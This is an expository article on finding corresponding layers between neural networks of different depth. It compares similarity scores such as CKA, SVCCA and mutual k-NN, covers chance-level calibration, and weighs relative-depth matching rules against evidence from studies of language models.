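# Matching layers between neural networks of different depth

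## Measuring the similarity of every pair of layers

A neural network processes its input in a sequence of layers, each of which works on the output of the ones before it. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer is one block of the network. Researchers tie many of their findings about a model to a single layer. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as whether a text is positive, from a layer's output. A steering vector is a direction that they add to that output to change the model's behaviour. Networks often differ in their number of layers, so a finding at layer 6 of a 12-layer model has no obvious place in a 24-layer one. To reuse it, a researcher has to find the layer's counterpart, meaning the layer of the other model that represents inputs most similarly or at which the finding still works.

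The most direct way to find a layer's counterpart in another model is to score it against every layer of that model. Doing so for all layers of both models fills a similarity matrix, a table with one row per layer of model A and one column per layer of model B. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 cells. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose n inputs, say 2,048 passages of text, and use the same ones for every cell.
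2. Run both models on all of them and store the activation at each layer, meaning the vector that the layer outputs.
3. Reduce each passage to one vector per layer, since a language model produces a vector for every token.
4. Stack one layer's vectors into a matrix with n rows and as many columns as the layer is wide, and subtract each column's mean.
5. Score every matrix from A against every matrix from B, and read along the row of the layer whose counterpart you want.

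Researchers differ on step 3. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 language models, uses the activation at the last input token. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) averages the activations over all tokens. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) treats each of 75,804 tokens as a separate input in its tests of translation models.

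Each row of the activation matrices corresponds to the same passage in both models, but the seventh neuron of one model is unrelated to the seventh neuron of the other, and the layers usually differ in width. A usable score therefore has to compare how each layer arranges the passages relative to one another.

### Three scores

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common choice. With X and Y as the centred matrices of the two layers,

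$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals a sum over all pairs of inputs, in which each term multiplies the pair's dot product in A by its dot product in B. The score is therefore high when inputs that lie close in direction in one layer also do so in the other.

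For four inputs, layer A's two neurons have activations X of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and layer B's single neuron has activations Y of 1, −1, 0 and 0. Layer B has kept A's first axis and lost the second. XᵀY is (2, 0), with squared norm 4. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and a norm of √8, about 2.83, and YᵀY is 2, so CKA is 4 / (2.83 × 2) = 0.71. Rotating A's plane by any angle or doubling every activation doesn't change this score. Stretching only A's first axis threefold raises it to 36 / (18.1 × 2) = 0.99, because the second axis, which B still lacks, now carries just a tenth of A's variance.

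Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity to large directions because networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). A score that discards scale counts a match in those components the same as a match in tiny ones.

CKA is unaffected by rotation, so a high score means that two layers arrange inputs similarly but doesn't provide a way to translate a direction from one to the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models, with a linear map fitted from one layer to another. Composing the map with a random rotation lowered its R² on held-out data to about −0.96, worse than predicting the mean. CKA stayed exactly the same because its formula doesn't include the map.

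Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) works in two stages. It first keeps, for each layer, the principal components that together explain a set share of the variance (99% in the usual recipe) and drops the rest. It then looks for the combination of A's remaining columns and the combination of B's that correlate most strongly, then for the next such pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The score is the mean of the r correlations:

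$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$$

SVCCA counts every direction that survives the cut equally, so stretching an axis doesn't change the score as long as the same directions survive. In the example above, SVCCA is 1 both before and after the stretch. It is less sensitive to stretching than CKA, but a score can be too insensitive. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unchanged by every invertible linear map gives the same value to all full-rank layers at least as wide as the number of inputs. With 2,048 inputs and layers 4,096 wide, plain canonical correlation therefore gives the same score to every pair of full-rank layers, and SVCCA scores can differ only because of the cut.

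Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual k-NN) drops distances altogether. For each input i, list the k inputs nearest to it in layer A, call that set N_A(i), and do the same in B. Then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that on average three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both layers. Rotation, rescaling and even a nonlinear change to all distances leave the score unchanged, as long as the neighbours stay in the same order.

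### Added layers fall between the old ones

Kornblith and colleagues did much to establish the practice of matching layers with such a matrix through their work on image networks. They first ran a test in which the correct matches were known. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked up the most similar layer in another, and the correct match was the layer in the same position. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a linear regression from one layer to the other and at most 15.1% for SVCCA.

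They then compared CIFAR-10 networks of different depth, with and without residual connections (shortcuts that add a block's input to its output). They concluded from the CKA matrices that a deeper network's new layers are in effect inserted between the old ones. The other scores showed no meaningful correspondence between the architectures. But when they repeated the layers of a plain network eight times, more than half of the network came to resemble its last layer, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

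Two caveats apply to extending the 99.3% result to language models. First, Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, point out that Kornblith and colleagues did not cross-validate the more flexible scores, so those scores may have failed because of overfitting. Second, CKA did not always lead in the original paper. On Transformer encoders for English-to-German translation, with activations taken from the residual stream (the running vector that every block reads from and adds to), linear CKA found the right sublayer only 73.6% of the time, while a score based on canonical correlation reached 95.2%. A nonlinear version of CKA reached 98.1% with one kernel width and 76.2% with another. These figures are more relevant to language models, since most current work on them uses the residual stream.

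The broad ordering reappears in language models. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) gives the CKA matrix for Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on a set of programming problems. The highest values run along the main diagonal, which pairs shallow layers with shallow layers and deep layers with deep ones.

### Choosing the best cell

A row-wise maximum matches each layer of A to its best-scoring layer of B, and a column-wise maximum matches each layer of B to its best-scoring layer of A. The resulting pairs often disagree. Suppose layer A1 scores 0.80 with B1 and 0.90 with B2, while A2 scores 0.70 with B1 and 0.95 with B2. The row-wise maximum matches both A1 and A2 to B2, while the column-wise maximum matches B1 to A1 and B2 to A2. They disagree about A1 because B2 scores high with both layers of A.

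When A has 12 layers (rows) and B has 24 (columns), the row and column maxima cannot all agree. The 12 row maxima fall in at most 12 columns, so at least 12 column maxima are not also row maxima. Optimal transport and other methods that match all layers at once exist partly for this reason. Someone moving a finding from A to B can use the row maximum to find the most similar layer and then check the column, since a cell that is highest in both is a safer choice than one that is highest only in its row.

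Long runs of near-identical layers cause a different problem. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained image networks of many widths and depths and found that the large ones develop what they call block structure, a long stretch of layers that all score very high with one another. It appears when a network is large relative to its training data. Within the block a single principal component explains most of the variance, and each layer passes it on to the next. Once that component dominates both layers, CKA reduces to

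$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\approx\langle u_X,u_Y\rangle^2$$

the squared alignment of the two leading components. Every layer of the block carries the same component, so every layer of the block gets nearly the same score against any outside layer. The row is flat there. Which cell comes out on top depends on small accidents of the input sample, and a fresh sample can move the winner by many layers.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that layers outside the blocks often resemble layers in other architectures, while layers inside them do not, and that the size and position of a block vary between training runs of the same design. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) links the blocks to a small number of dominant inputs, and shows that changing the kernel in CKA alters the matrices of large networks considerably but barely affects those of a small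 network.

Averaging over several cells makes the estimate more stable. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) compares a language model with a variant that has a lookup memory added near the input. For each layer of the variant, the paper combines the five best-matching layers of the original into a single soft position. Layer 5 of the variant corresponds to about layer 12 of the original. *Lngram* (2026) applies the same kind of soft alignment to a related memory module and finds a shift of two to three layers, mostly in the middle of the network. Assuming that layers at equal positions correspond would hide both shifts. When a row is flat, however, the averaged position is just the middle of the plateau, and the data support a range of layers rather than a single one.

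### What two unrelated layers score

Gröger and colleagues show that raw scores have a floor that depends on the size of the models. If X and Y are independent noise with d_X and d_Y columns of unit variance, each covariance between a column of X and a column of Y averages zero, but over n inputs its square averages 1/(n−1). There are d_X·d_Y of these squares, so their sum, which is CKA's numerator up to a constant, averages d_X·d_Y/(n−1). After division by the denominator, chance CKA grows in proportion to width over sample size, d/n. Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder.

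Width also inflates the CKA score of layers that do share a signal. For two noisy copies of a shared signal, with the number of inputs fixed, CKA provably tends to 1 as the layers widen, however weak the true similarity.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply to Gröger and colleagues, give the exact value under random pairing:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

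Here PR is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions over which a layer spreads its variance. Width therefore affects chance CKA only to the extent that the layer uses it. On 2,048 inputs, two layers of width 4,096 have a chance CKA of about 0.67 if noise fills all their dimensions, and 0.02 if they spread their variance over only 40 directions.

For mutual k-NN, the score expected by chance is simpler to calculate. Two random sets of k neighbours, drawn from n−1 candidates, share k²/(n−1) members on average, which is a fraction k/(n−1) of each set. With k = 10 and n = 2,048, this is about 0.005, whatever the width. SVCCA is also largely insensitive to width, because it first projects each layer onto a small subspace.

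Searching for the best cell adds a second inflation, the depth confounder. Let M be the number of layer pairs, μ the chance score of a cell and σ a measure of its spread. If the probability that a cell exceeds μ by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), then the probability that at least one of M cells does so is at most M times that. This product only drops below 1 once t passes σ√(2 ln M). Adding up the remaining tail gives a bound on the expected chance maximum:

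$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}]\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

The bound holds even if the cells are not independent. For models of 12 and 24 layers, M is 288 and ln M is 5.66, so the tighter form bounds the chance maximum at 3.66σ above μ. For models of 26 and 42 layers, M is 1,092 and ln M is 7.00, so the bound is 4.01σ above μ. Having nearly four times as many cells raises the bound by about a third of σ.

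How much that matters depends on the score. For mutual k-NN with k = 10 and n = 2,048, the variance formula of Gröger and colleagues gives a σ of about 0.0005 if the inputs are treated as independent. The bound then moves from 0.0067 to 0.0068, which is negligible. The effect is larger for CKA. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with noise layers eight times as wide as the number of inputs, the raw maximum rose steadily as the number of layers per model increased from 2 to 128. The bound also assumes that μ is the same for all cells, but by Shi and colleagues' formula it varies between real CKA cells.

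### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues propose estimating the floor from the data by shuffling how inputs are paired between the two models and repeating the whole search.

1. Fill the similarity matrix and record its maximum.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for model B, using the same shuffle for all of B's layers, so that passage 1 in A now faces, say, passage 803 in B.
3. Refill the whole matrix and record the new maximum.
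4. Repeat at least 200 times.
5. Pool the real maximum with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles that is the 191st of 201 values.

The calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), where T is the real maximum and τ is the threshold, or zero if T is below τ. For example, if T is 0.60 and τ is 0.35, the score is 0.38. The p-value is the share of the 201 values that are at least as large as the real one. The real value is one of the 201, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

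Using one shuffle for all layers matters because neighbouring layers have correlated scores, and the shuffled maximum has to come from a matrix with the same correlations. Calibrating each cell separately and then taking the maximum does not work; in the simulations, those maxima still rose with depth. At 20 milliseconds per layer pair for 200 shuffles of linear CKA, the 1,092 cells of a 26-by-42 comparison take only about 22 seconds on one graphics card. The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. When they are not, as with tokens from the same document, the shuffle has to preserve the grouping.

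Gröger and colleagues applied the test to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. They ran 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images, and correlated each pair's best score with the capability of the language model. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but left it near 0.85 for mutual k-NN. They interpret this to mean that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration for every score it compares.

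Shi and colleagues dispute what the fall in CKA means. They find that the threshold for a maximum depends on the layer pair with the highest chance floor, which may not be the pair with the best real match. If the highest floor rises with model size at least as fast as the real scores, calibration can erase a genuine trend. They tested four families of language models, each against 17 vision models, and measured the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score.

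| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at mid depth or at the last layer, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. This is fairly strong evidence that taking the maximum produced the fall as much as the models did.

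The uneven floor also matters when finding the best match within a single row. Raw CKA gives unrelated layers a higher score when they spread their variance over more directions, so the row maximum tends to favour such layers. Mutual k-NN has the same floor in every cell. Debiased CKA has a floor of zero everywhere because its estimator averages zero for unrelated layers. Nguyen and colleagues used the same estimator to compute CKA in batches of 256 inputs without holding all activations in memory. Mutual k-NN and debiased CKA are both better defaults than raw CKA for picking a cell.

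Mutual k-NN scores depend on k relative to the number of inputs, n, because with more inputs each input's k nearest neighbors lie closer to it and the comparison becomes finer. When Shi and colleagues raised n from 256 to 16,384 at k = 10, the median score of vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the scores of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed barely changed. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if their ratios of k to n are similar.

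Even a well-calibrated test of the maximum similarity is easy to pass. All 204 of Gröger and colleagues' model pairs were significant at the 5% level, for both CKA and mutual k-NN, although one model in each pair processes images and the other text. The shuffle destroys every correspondence between inputs, so the test compares the observed match with no relationship. Two language models will pass it at many pairs of layers. If layer 12 of one model is most similar to layer 20 of the other, a p-value of 0.005 shows that the match beats chance, but not that layer 20 is a better match than layer 19 or 21.

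Judging whether the best match in a row is reliable requires knowing how much the difference between neighbouring cells varies. One simple way to check is to resample the inputs with replacement, recompute the row each time and count how often the same layer scores highest. A layer that consistently scores highest can still be the wrong match. Avitan and Golan generated data from one of 20 known vision models, refitted all 20 to those data with a flexible linear map, and found that the true source fitted best in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with millions of simulated trials. They could count the errors because they knew the source, and Kornblith and colleagues could because their ten networks shared one design, but the correct matches between a 12-layer and a 24-layer model are not known.

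## Matching layers by relative depth

Filling a similarity matrix takes thousands of texts and a run of both models. Many researchers skip it and work out the target layer from the two layer counts alone. The usual rule keeps relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its model, constant:

$$\ell_B=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{\ell_A}{L_A}\,L_B\right)$$

Here ℓ_A is the source layer, L_A is the number of layers in its model and L_B is the number of layers in the target model. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, has a relative depth of 0.31. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and 10/32 × 42 is 13.1, so the rule gives layer 13.

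### Three rules that need only layer counts

Two alternative rules take just as little computation. One matches layers with the same number, so layer 10 goes to layer 10. The other matches layers by their distance from the output, so layer 10 of 32, which has 22 layers after it, goes to layer 20 of 42.

If the target model has D more layers than the source, all three rules match source layer ℓ_A to target layer ℓ_A + wD. The weight w is 0 for the same layer number, 1 for counting back from the last layer, and ℓ_A/L_A for relative depth, so relative depth nearly agrees with the same-number rule close to the input and with counting back close to the output. The table shows the matches each rule gives for three layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

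| Target model | Rule | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | Same number | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| | Relative depth | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| | Counting back | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) | Same number | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| | Relative depth | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| | Counting back | 58 | 68 | 78 |

The rules make different assumptions about what the deeper model's extra layers do. The same-number rule is right if the deeper model repeats the shallower model's work and then adds more at the end. Counting back from the final layer is right if the deeper model does its extra work first and the final layers do the same things in both models. Matching by relative depth is right if the deeper model goes through the same stages in smaller steps.

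Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, feed one model's key-value cache (the keys and values that attention layers store for each token) into another model through trained modules. They match the two models' layers by counting back from the last layer instead of by relative depth, because that mapping is simpler and did slightly better in their experiments, though they give no numbers.

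Relative depth has two versions. Fu and colleagues number layers from 0 and divide by L − 1 rather than L, which pairs the first layers of the two models and also the last layers. The two versions differ by at most L_B/L_A − 1 layers. This is a third of a layer between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but four layers when one model has 16 layers and the other has 80, with the largest difference at the start of the network. Confusing numbering from 0 with numbering from 1 adds an error of one layer, so a published layer number is only usable with its numbering convention.

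Researchers often adopt the proportional rule without testing it. Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026), in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, spread the layers of a shallow network evenly over those of a deeper one, then trained the shallow network to resemble the deeper one. They compared different choices of which layers to align and found that the upper half worked best, but they always started from the proportional mapping.

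### Nearest neighbours in 24 language models

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for the proportional rule. Wolfram and Schein compared 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They ran 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news pages, through each model and recorded the activation at each text's last token after every block. For each of the 276 model pairs, they then computed a matrix of similarities between the two models' layers, using mutual k-NN with k = 10.

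The matrices have a bright diagonal. Wolfram and Schein also plotted the depth of each layer in one model against the depth of the most similar layer in the other, and they report that the two depths stay close to proportional in every pair of models. Middle layers match about as well as early and late ones. Changing k, even to 1, raised or lowered the scores but left the diagonal in place. Wolfram and Schein conclude that language models pass through a shared sequence of geometries, "stretched and squeezed to fit into different architectures".

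To test the pattern formally, they had to define "near the diagonal" for a matrix that isn't square. For a model with n layers and a shallower one with m, their generalised diagonal contains the cells in which layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one satisfy

$$j\le i\le j+n-m$$

In all 276 pairs the mean similarity inside this band is higher than outside it. An ordinary t-test gives p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it treats the cells as independent, and neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations. So they ran a block bootstrap:

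1. Cut the matrix into overlapping 5 × 5 blocks, wrapping around at the edges.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and tile them into a new matrix of the same size. Nearby cells still resemble one another, but any large-scale diagonal is gone.
3. Record the difference between the mean inside the band and the mean outside it.
4. Repeat 100,000 times, and take the share of scrambled matrices with a difference at least as large as the real one as the p-value.

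For most pairs, no scrambled matrix gave a difference as large as the real one. The largest p-value was 0.005 with 5 × 5 blocks and 0.015 with 10 × 10 blocks. The claim that every pair shows the pattern depends on the largest p-value, so it holds at the 5% level.

But the test is much less specific than the rule. One edge of the band, i = j, is the same-number rule, and the other, i = j + n − m, is counting back from the output. The proportional line runs from the first edge to the second, so all three rules lie inside the band and the test can't distinguish between them. The band widens quickly as the depths diverge. It covers 3% of the cells for two 32-layer models, 26% for Llama-3.1-8B against Gemma-2-9B, and 61% for Mistral-7B, with 32 layers, against Llama-3.1-70B, with 80. The p-values rule out layers matching regardless of depth, but the case for proportionality in particular rests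 on the plots of best matches, which have no statistical test.

### An example that seems to break the rule

Wolfram and Schein open with a web page about ice climbing and list its ten nearest neighbours among the other texts at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The two lists share seven texts, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Many of the neighbours end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may be what both layers respond to. At layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours are different from those at layer 10, and six of them are also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

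The proportional rule matches layer 10 to layer 13 and layer 30 to layer 39, while the example gives layers 20 and 40. The rule is off by one layer for the second pair but by seven for the first, whose relative depths are 0.31 in one model and 0.48 in the other. If we read the example as a list of matched layers, it is evidence against the proportional rule and for counting back from the last layer, which gives both matches exactly.

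That reading is mistaken, because Wolfram and Schein call the layers "corresponding" but never present them as the best matches. When they discuss the full matrix for the same two models, they write that the most similar layers are at similar relative depths, and their example is "30% of the way through", which is about layer 13 of 42. Both pairs in the example lie on the edge of the band that matches layers by counting back from the last one. Choosing round layer numbers ten apart would put them there.

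The similarity can be broad. On this text, a layer seven positions from the rule's choice still shares most of its nearest neighbours with the source layer. One text isn't enough to establish how fast the score falls off on average. A researcher who took "10 to 20" from this paper as an exact layer match would still be using a pair that the paper's own matrix doesn't support.

### Where the line bends

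Layers depart most clearly from relative-depth matching when the models differ greatly in depth. In the similarity matrix for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, the early layers pair almost one to one, but the long middle stretch of the Llama model corresponds to only a few Mistral layers. The late layers all resemble one another, so the diagonal is fainter there. Wolfram and Schein describe this pattern as typical. They suggest that the first 15 to 20 layers correspond with little compression because every model has to parse its input, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can do in fewer layers.

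Taken literally, this makes the proportional rule badly wrong in the early layers. The rule matches layer 15 of Mistral-7B to layer 37 or 38 of the 70B model, while one-to-one pairing matches it to about layer 15, a gap of more than a quarter of the larger model's depth. This is hard to reconcile with their other statement, that best matches stay near proportional in every pair, and "almost one to one" may describe a stretch shorter than 15 layers here. When matching an early layer to a model more than twice as deep, it is worth checking the layer with the same number as well as the one at the same relative depth.

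The choice of inputs matters as well. Wolfram and Schein report three cases in which it changes the picture:

- When one model reads English book passages and the other reads German translations of them, similarity falls and only a weak diagonal remains. Middle layers resemble one another more than they resemble early or late layers.
- The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B match at all depths on web text. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, their late layers diverge, even though both versions have 42 layers and the rule is trivially exact.
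- On random strings of 100 characters, the models still agree on many neighbours but the diagonal disappears. Early and late layers of all models resemble one another because they group strings by their last few characters, and middle layers of different models don't match.

The random strings show that two transformers need not line up from end to end, even though neighbouring layers within each are always alike because they share the residual stream. So the diagonal on web text is not an automatic result of that similarity. The inputs used to justify a match should therefore resemble the inputs on which the finding will be used. For instance, news articles shouldn't be used to choose the late layer for a steering vector that works on instructions.

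*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns the correspondence from data and also finds a bent line. Much of the learned weight falls near the relative-depth line, but when the two models differ in depth, the weights curve away from it in the middle of the network. The correspondence is less clear for pairs that include a Gemma model. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) rejects depth as a guide, arguing that it gives no reliable one-to-one correspondence between architectures and citing the CKA work of Kornblith and colleagues. That work only partly supports the claim, since it also found that the new layers of a deeper network fall between the old ones.

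### Linear maps between a small and a large Qwen model

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, wanted to know what the extra layers of a deep model do. A deeper model might use them for computations that a shallow one has no room for, or it might spread the same computation over more steps. To find out, they took Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, with 48, and fitted a separate linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. That is 1,344 maps, and fitting them took 80 GPU-days. For layer m of the small model and layer l of the large one, the score is the relative error

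$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B}-f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{14B}\rVert_2}$$

where h is an activation and f_lm the fitted map.

Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if the large model did new computation, that computation would be hard to predict from the small model, and only about as many layers would be predictable as the small model has. Instead, the errors were lowest along a clear diagonal, near equal relative depth. They read this as a sign that the large model is "more likely a 'stretched out' version of the shallow model".

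The diagonal supports part of this. If the 14B model repeated the small model's 28 layers and then did something new in its other 20, the low errors would follow the line where the layer numbers match and stop at layer 28. Instead, they run from corner to corner, so the extra layers don't form a separate stage at the end.

Linear predictability alone doesn't establish the stronger claim that the large model computes little that is new. The error weights each direction by its size, so a small but important feature can have little effect on it. Suppose a map leaves 20% of a layer's squared norm unexplained, which is a relative error of 0.447. If the large model then adds a new feature that carries 1% of the squared norm and is absent from the small model, the error rises only to 0.458, a change too small to see on a heat map. The error can also be low because its denominator includes the average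 activation, which can be large in transformers. A map that reproduced only this average would already remove much of the error.

A linear map between two models' activations can also fit well when the models compute the same information in different ways. Testing whether they use the same steps requires interventions, such as deleting a feature in each model and comparing what changes downstream.

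The matrix is also better suited to finding the small-model counterpart of a large-model layer than the reverse. Errors are comparable among small-model layers that predict the same large-model layer, because the target and the denominator stay fixed. They are less comparable across large-model layers because, as Csordás and colleagues observe, some layers of the 14B model are easier to predict than others whatever the source. This makes the matrix less useful for applying a small-model finding to a larger model, which requires finding the large-model counterpart of a small-model layer.

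Besides the maps, their case for stretching rests on an experiment that skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect on later computation, as one would expect if those layers mostly refine the next-token prediction. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) adds support from a setting in which the right computation is known. It trains transformers of several depths on a synthetic task that a seven-step belief-propagation algorithm (which passes probabilities between connected variables) can solve. The trend in similarity from layer to layer kept its shape as depth changed, so the transformers stretched the same steps over the available layers. The task takes only seven steps, however, so extra layers had nothing new to compute. Natural language has no such limit, and Csordás and colleagues find in a regression over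 132 open models that deeper models perform better.

They acknowledge that the linear-map result comes from a single pair of models. Another of their results suggests that layers don't correspond proportionally in all models. In the Llama models and the smaller Qwen 3 models, layers change their behavior around the middle of the network. In Qwen 3 32B, the layers before about layer 40 of 64 mostly don't build on what the model computed at earlier tokens, and the later layers combine it. Matching by relative depth between Qwen 3 32B and one of the other models would therefore misplace a finding tied to that transition.

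### Comparing the rule with layers picked by SVCCA

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained connectors, small maps that translate one model's activations into another's, between layers in three pairs of models. To choose the layers, they picked one from the smaller model more or less arbitrarily, computed SVCCA between it and every layer of the larger model on a small sample of tokens, and chose the layer with the highest score. They number layers from 0 and take activations before a layer's computation, so their layer 6 is the state after six blocks and the proportional rule applies without correction.

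| Models (layers) | Source layer | SVCCA pick | Relative depth | Same number | Counting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12) to medium (24) | 6 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Pythia-70M (6) to 160M (12) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) to 9B (42) | 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 | 36 |

The proportional rule misses the SVCCA pick by two, two and one layers. It comes closest for GPT-2 and Gemma, while the same-number rule comes closest for Pythia. Counting back is worst for GPT-2 and Pythia. A two-layer miss matters more in a small model because it is a larger share of the network, such as a sixth of Pythia-160M.

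For GPT-2 and Pythia, where the source layer is exactly halfway, SVCCA matched it to a layer before the halfway point of the larger model (0.42 and 0.33). We would expect a shift in this direction if early layers pair nearly one to one and the stretching starts later, as in the matrix for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. But two layer pairs are very weak evidence for a general correction.

The SVCCA picks are also too uncertain to serve as the correct answers for judging the rule. SVCCA did poorly in Kornblith and colleagues' test with known matches, and where neighbouring scores are nearly equal, a different sample of tokens could move the pick by a layer or two, which is about as much as the two methods disagree. The comparison shows that two rough methods give similar answers, but not which is closer to the right layer.

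### Letting the rules compete on tasks

A matching rule can also be tested by building a system that depends on it. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, with a system in which a large model reads the prompt and a small one writes the answer. At each layer of the small model, a trained linear projection adds in the activation of one layer of the large model, and both models stay frozen. The small model is Qwen3-1.7B, with 28 layers, and the large model is either Qwen3-8B, with 36, or Qwen3-235B, with 94. Matching layers by counting back from the output therefore leaves out the first 66 layers of Qwen3-235B, whereas matching by relative depth uses layers from across the whole model.

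The table gives accuracy in percent. In all rows but the last, Shen and colleagues trained the projections to imitate example answers. In the last row they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

| Task | 235B, relative depth | 235B, counting back | 8B, relative depth | 8B, counting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (science questions) | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 77.2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
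| Chemistry, answer only | 79.1 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 52.9 |
| Chemistry, with reasoning | 50.2 | 57.8 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5 | 85.6 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | 89.4 | 86.5 | – | – |

With imitation training, counting back does better in seven of the ten comparisons, consistent with the small advantage Fu and colleagues saw in a system also trained by imitation. Relative depth does better with reinforcement learning, and it has the largest lead in the table, 24 points on chemistry with the 8B model. Shen and colleagues conclude that the better rule depends on both the task and the training objective.

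These scores are only indirect evidence about which layers correspond. The projections can learn to improve the small model even when the large model's activations carry nothing useful, so Shen and colleagues ran controls, which included signals unrelated to the question. On GSM8K, the controls did about as well as the full system, so those results provide little evidence about layer correspondence. On chemistry, the full system clearly beat the controls, so the choice of source layer could matter more there. Even then, a matching rule can score best because late layers of the large model hold information close to the answer, whether or not they match the layers that receive it.

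Their experiments on newer models suggest that layer type matters as well as depth. Qwen3.5 models mix layers with full attention over the whole prompt and layers with a cheaper linear form of attention. Shen and colleagues connected the 122B model to the 4B one, trained with reinforcement learning, and tested on 500 competition mathematics problems. Plain relative depth scored 89.70%, below counting back at 90.75%. When they shifted the match for each full-attention layer of the small model to the nearest full-attention layer of the large one, relative depth rose to 91.25%. The accuracy of counting back moved from 88.60% to 82.95% and then to 89.20% between successive checkpoints, so the half-point lead is too small to rank the two rules. The gain of a point and a half from matching layer types is also within that range, but the adjustment takes no extra work when the architecture of both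 models is known.

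## Aligning all layers at once by dynamic programming and optimal transport

A researcher transferring findings about ten layers of one model to another could pick the highest-scoring target layer in each layer's row of the similarity matrix. These separate choices are often inconsistent. When neighbouring cells have nearly equal scores, noise can match layer 10 to layer 17 and layer 11 to layer 15, reversing their order. Several source layers can also match the same target layer, leaving its neighbours unused.

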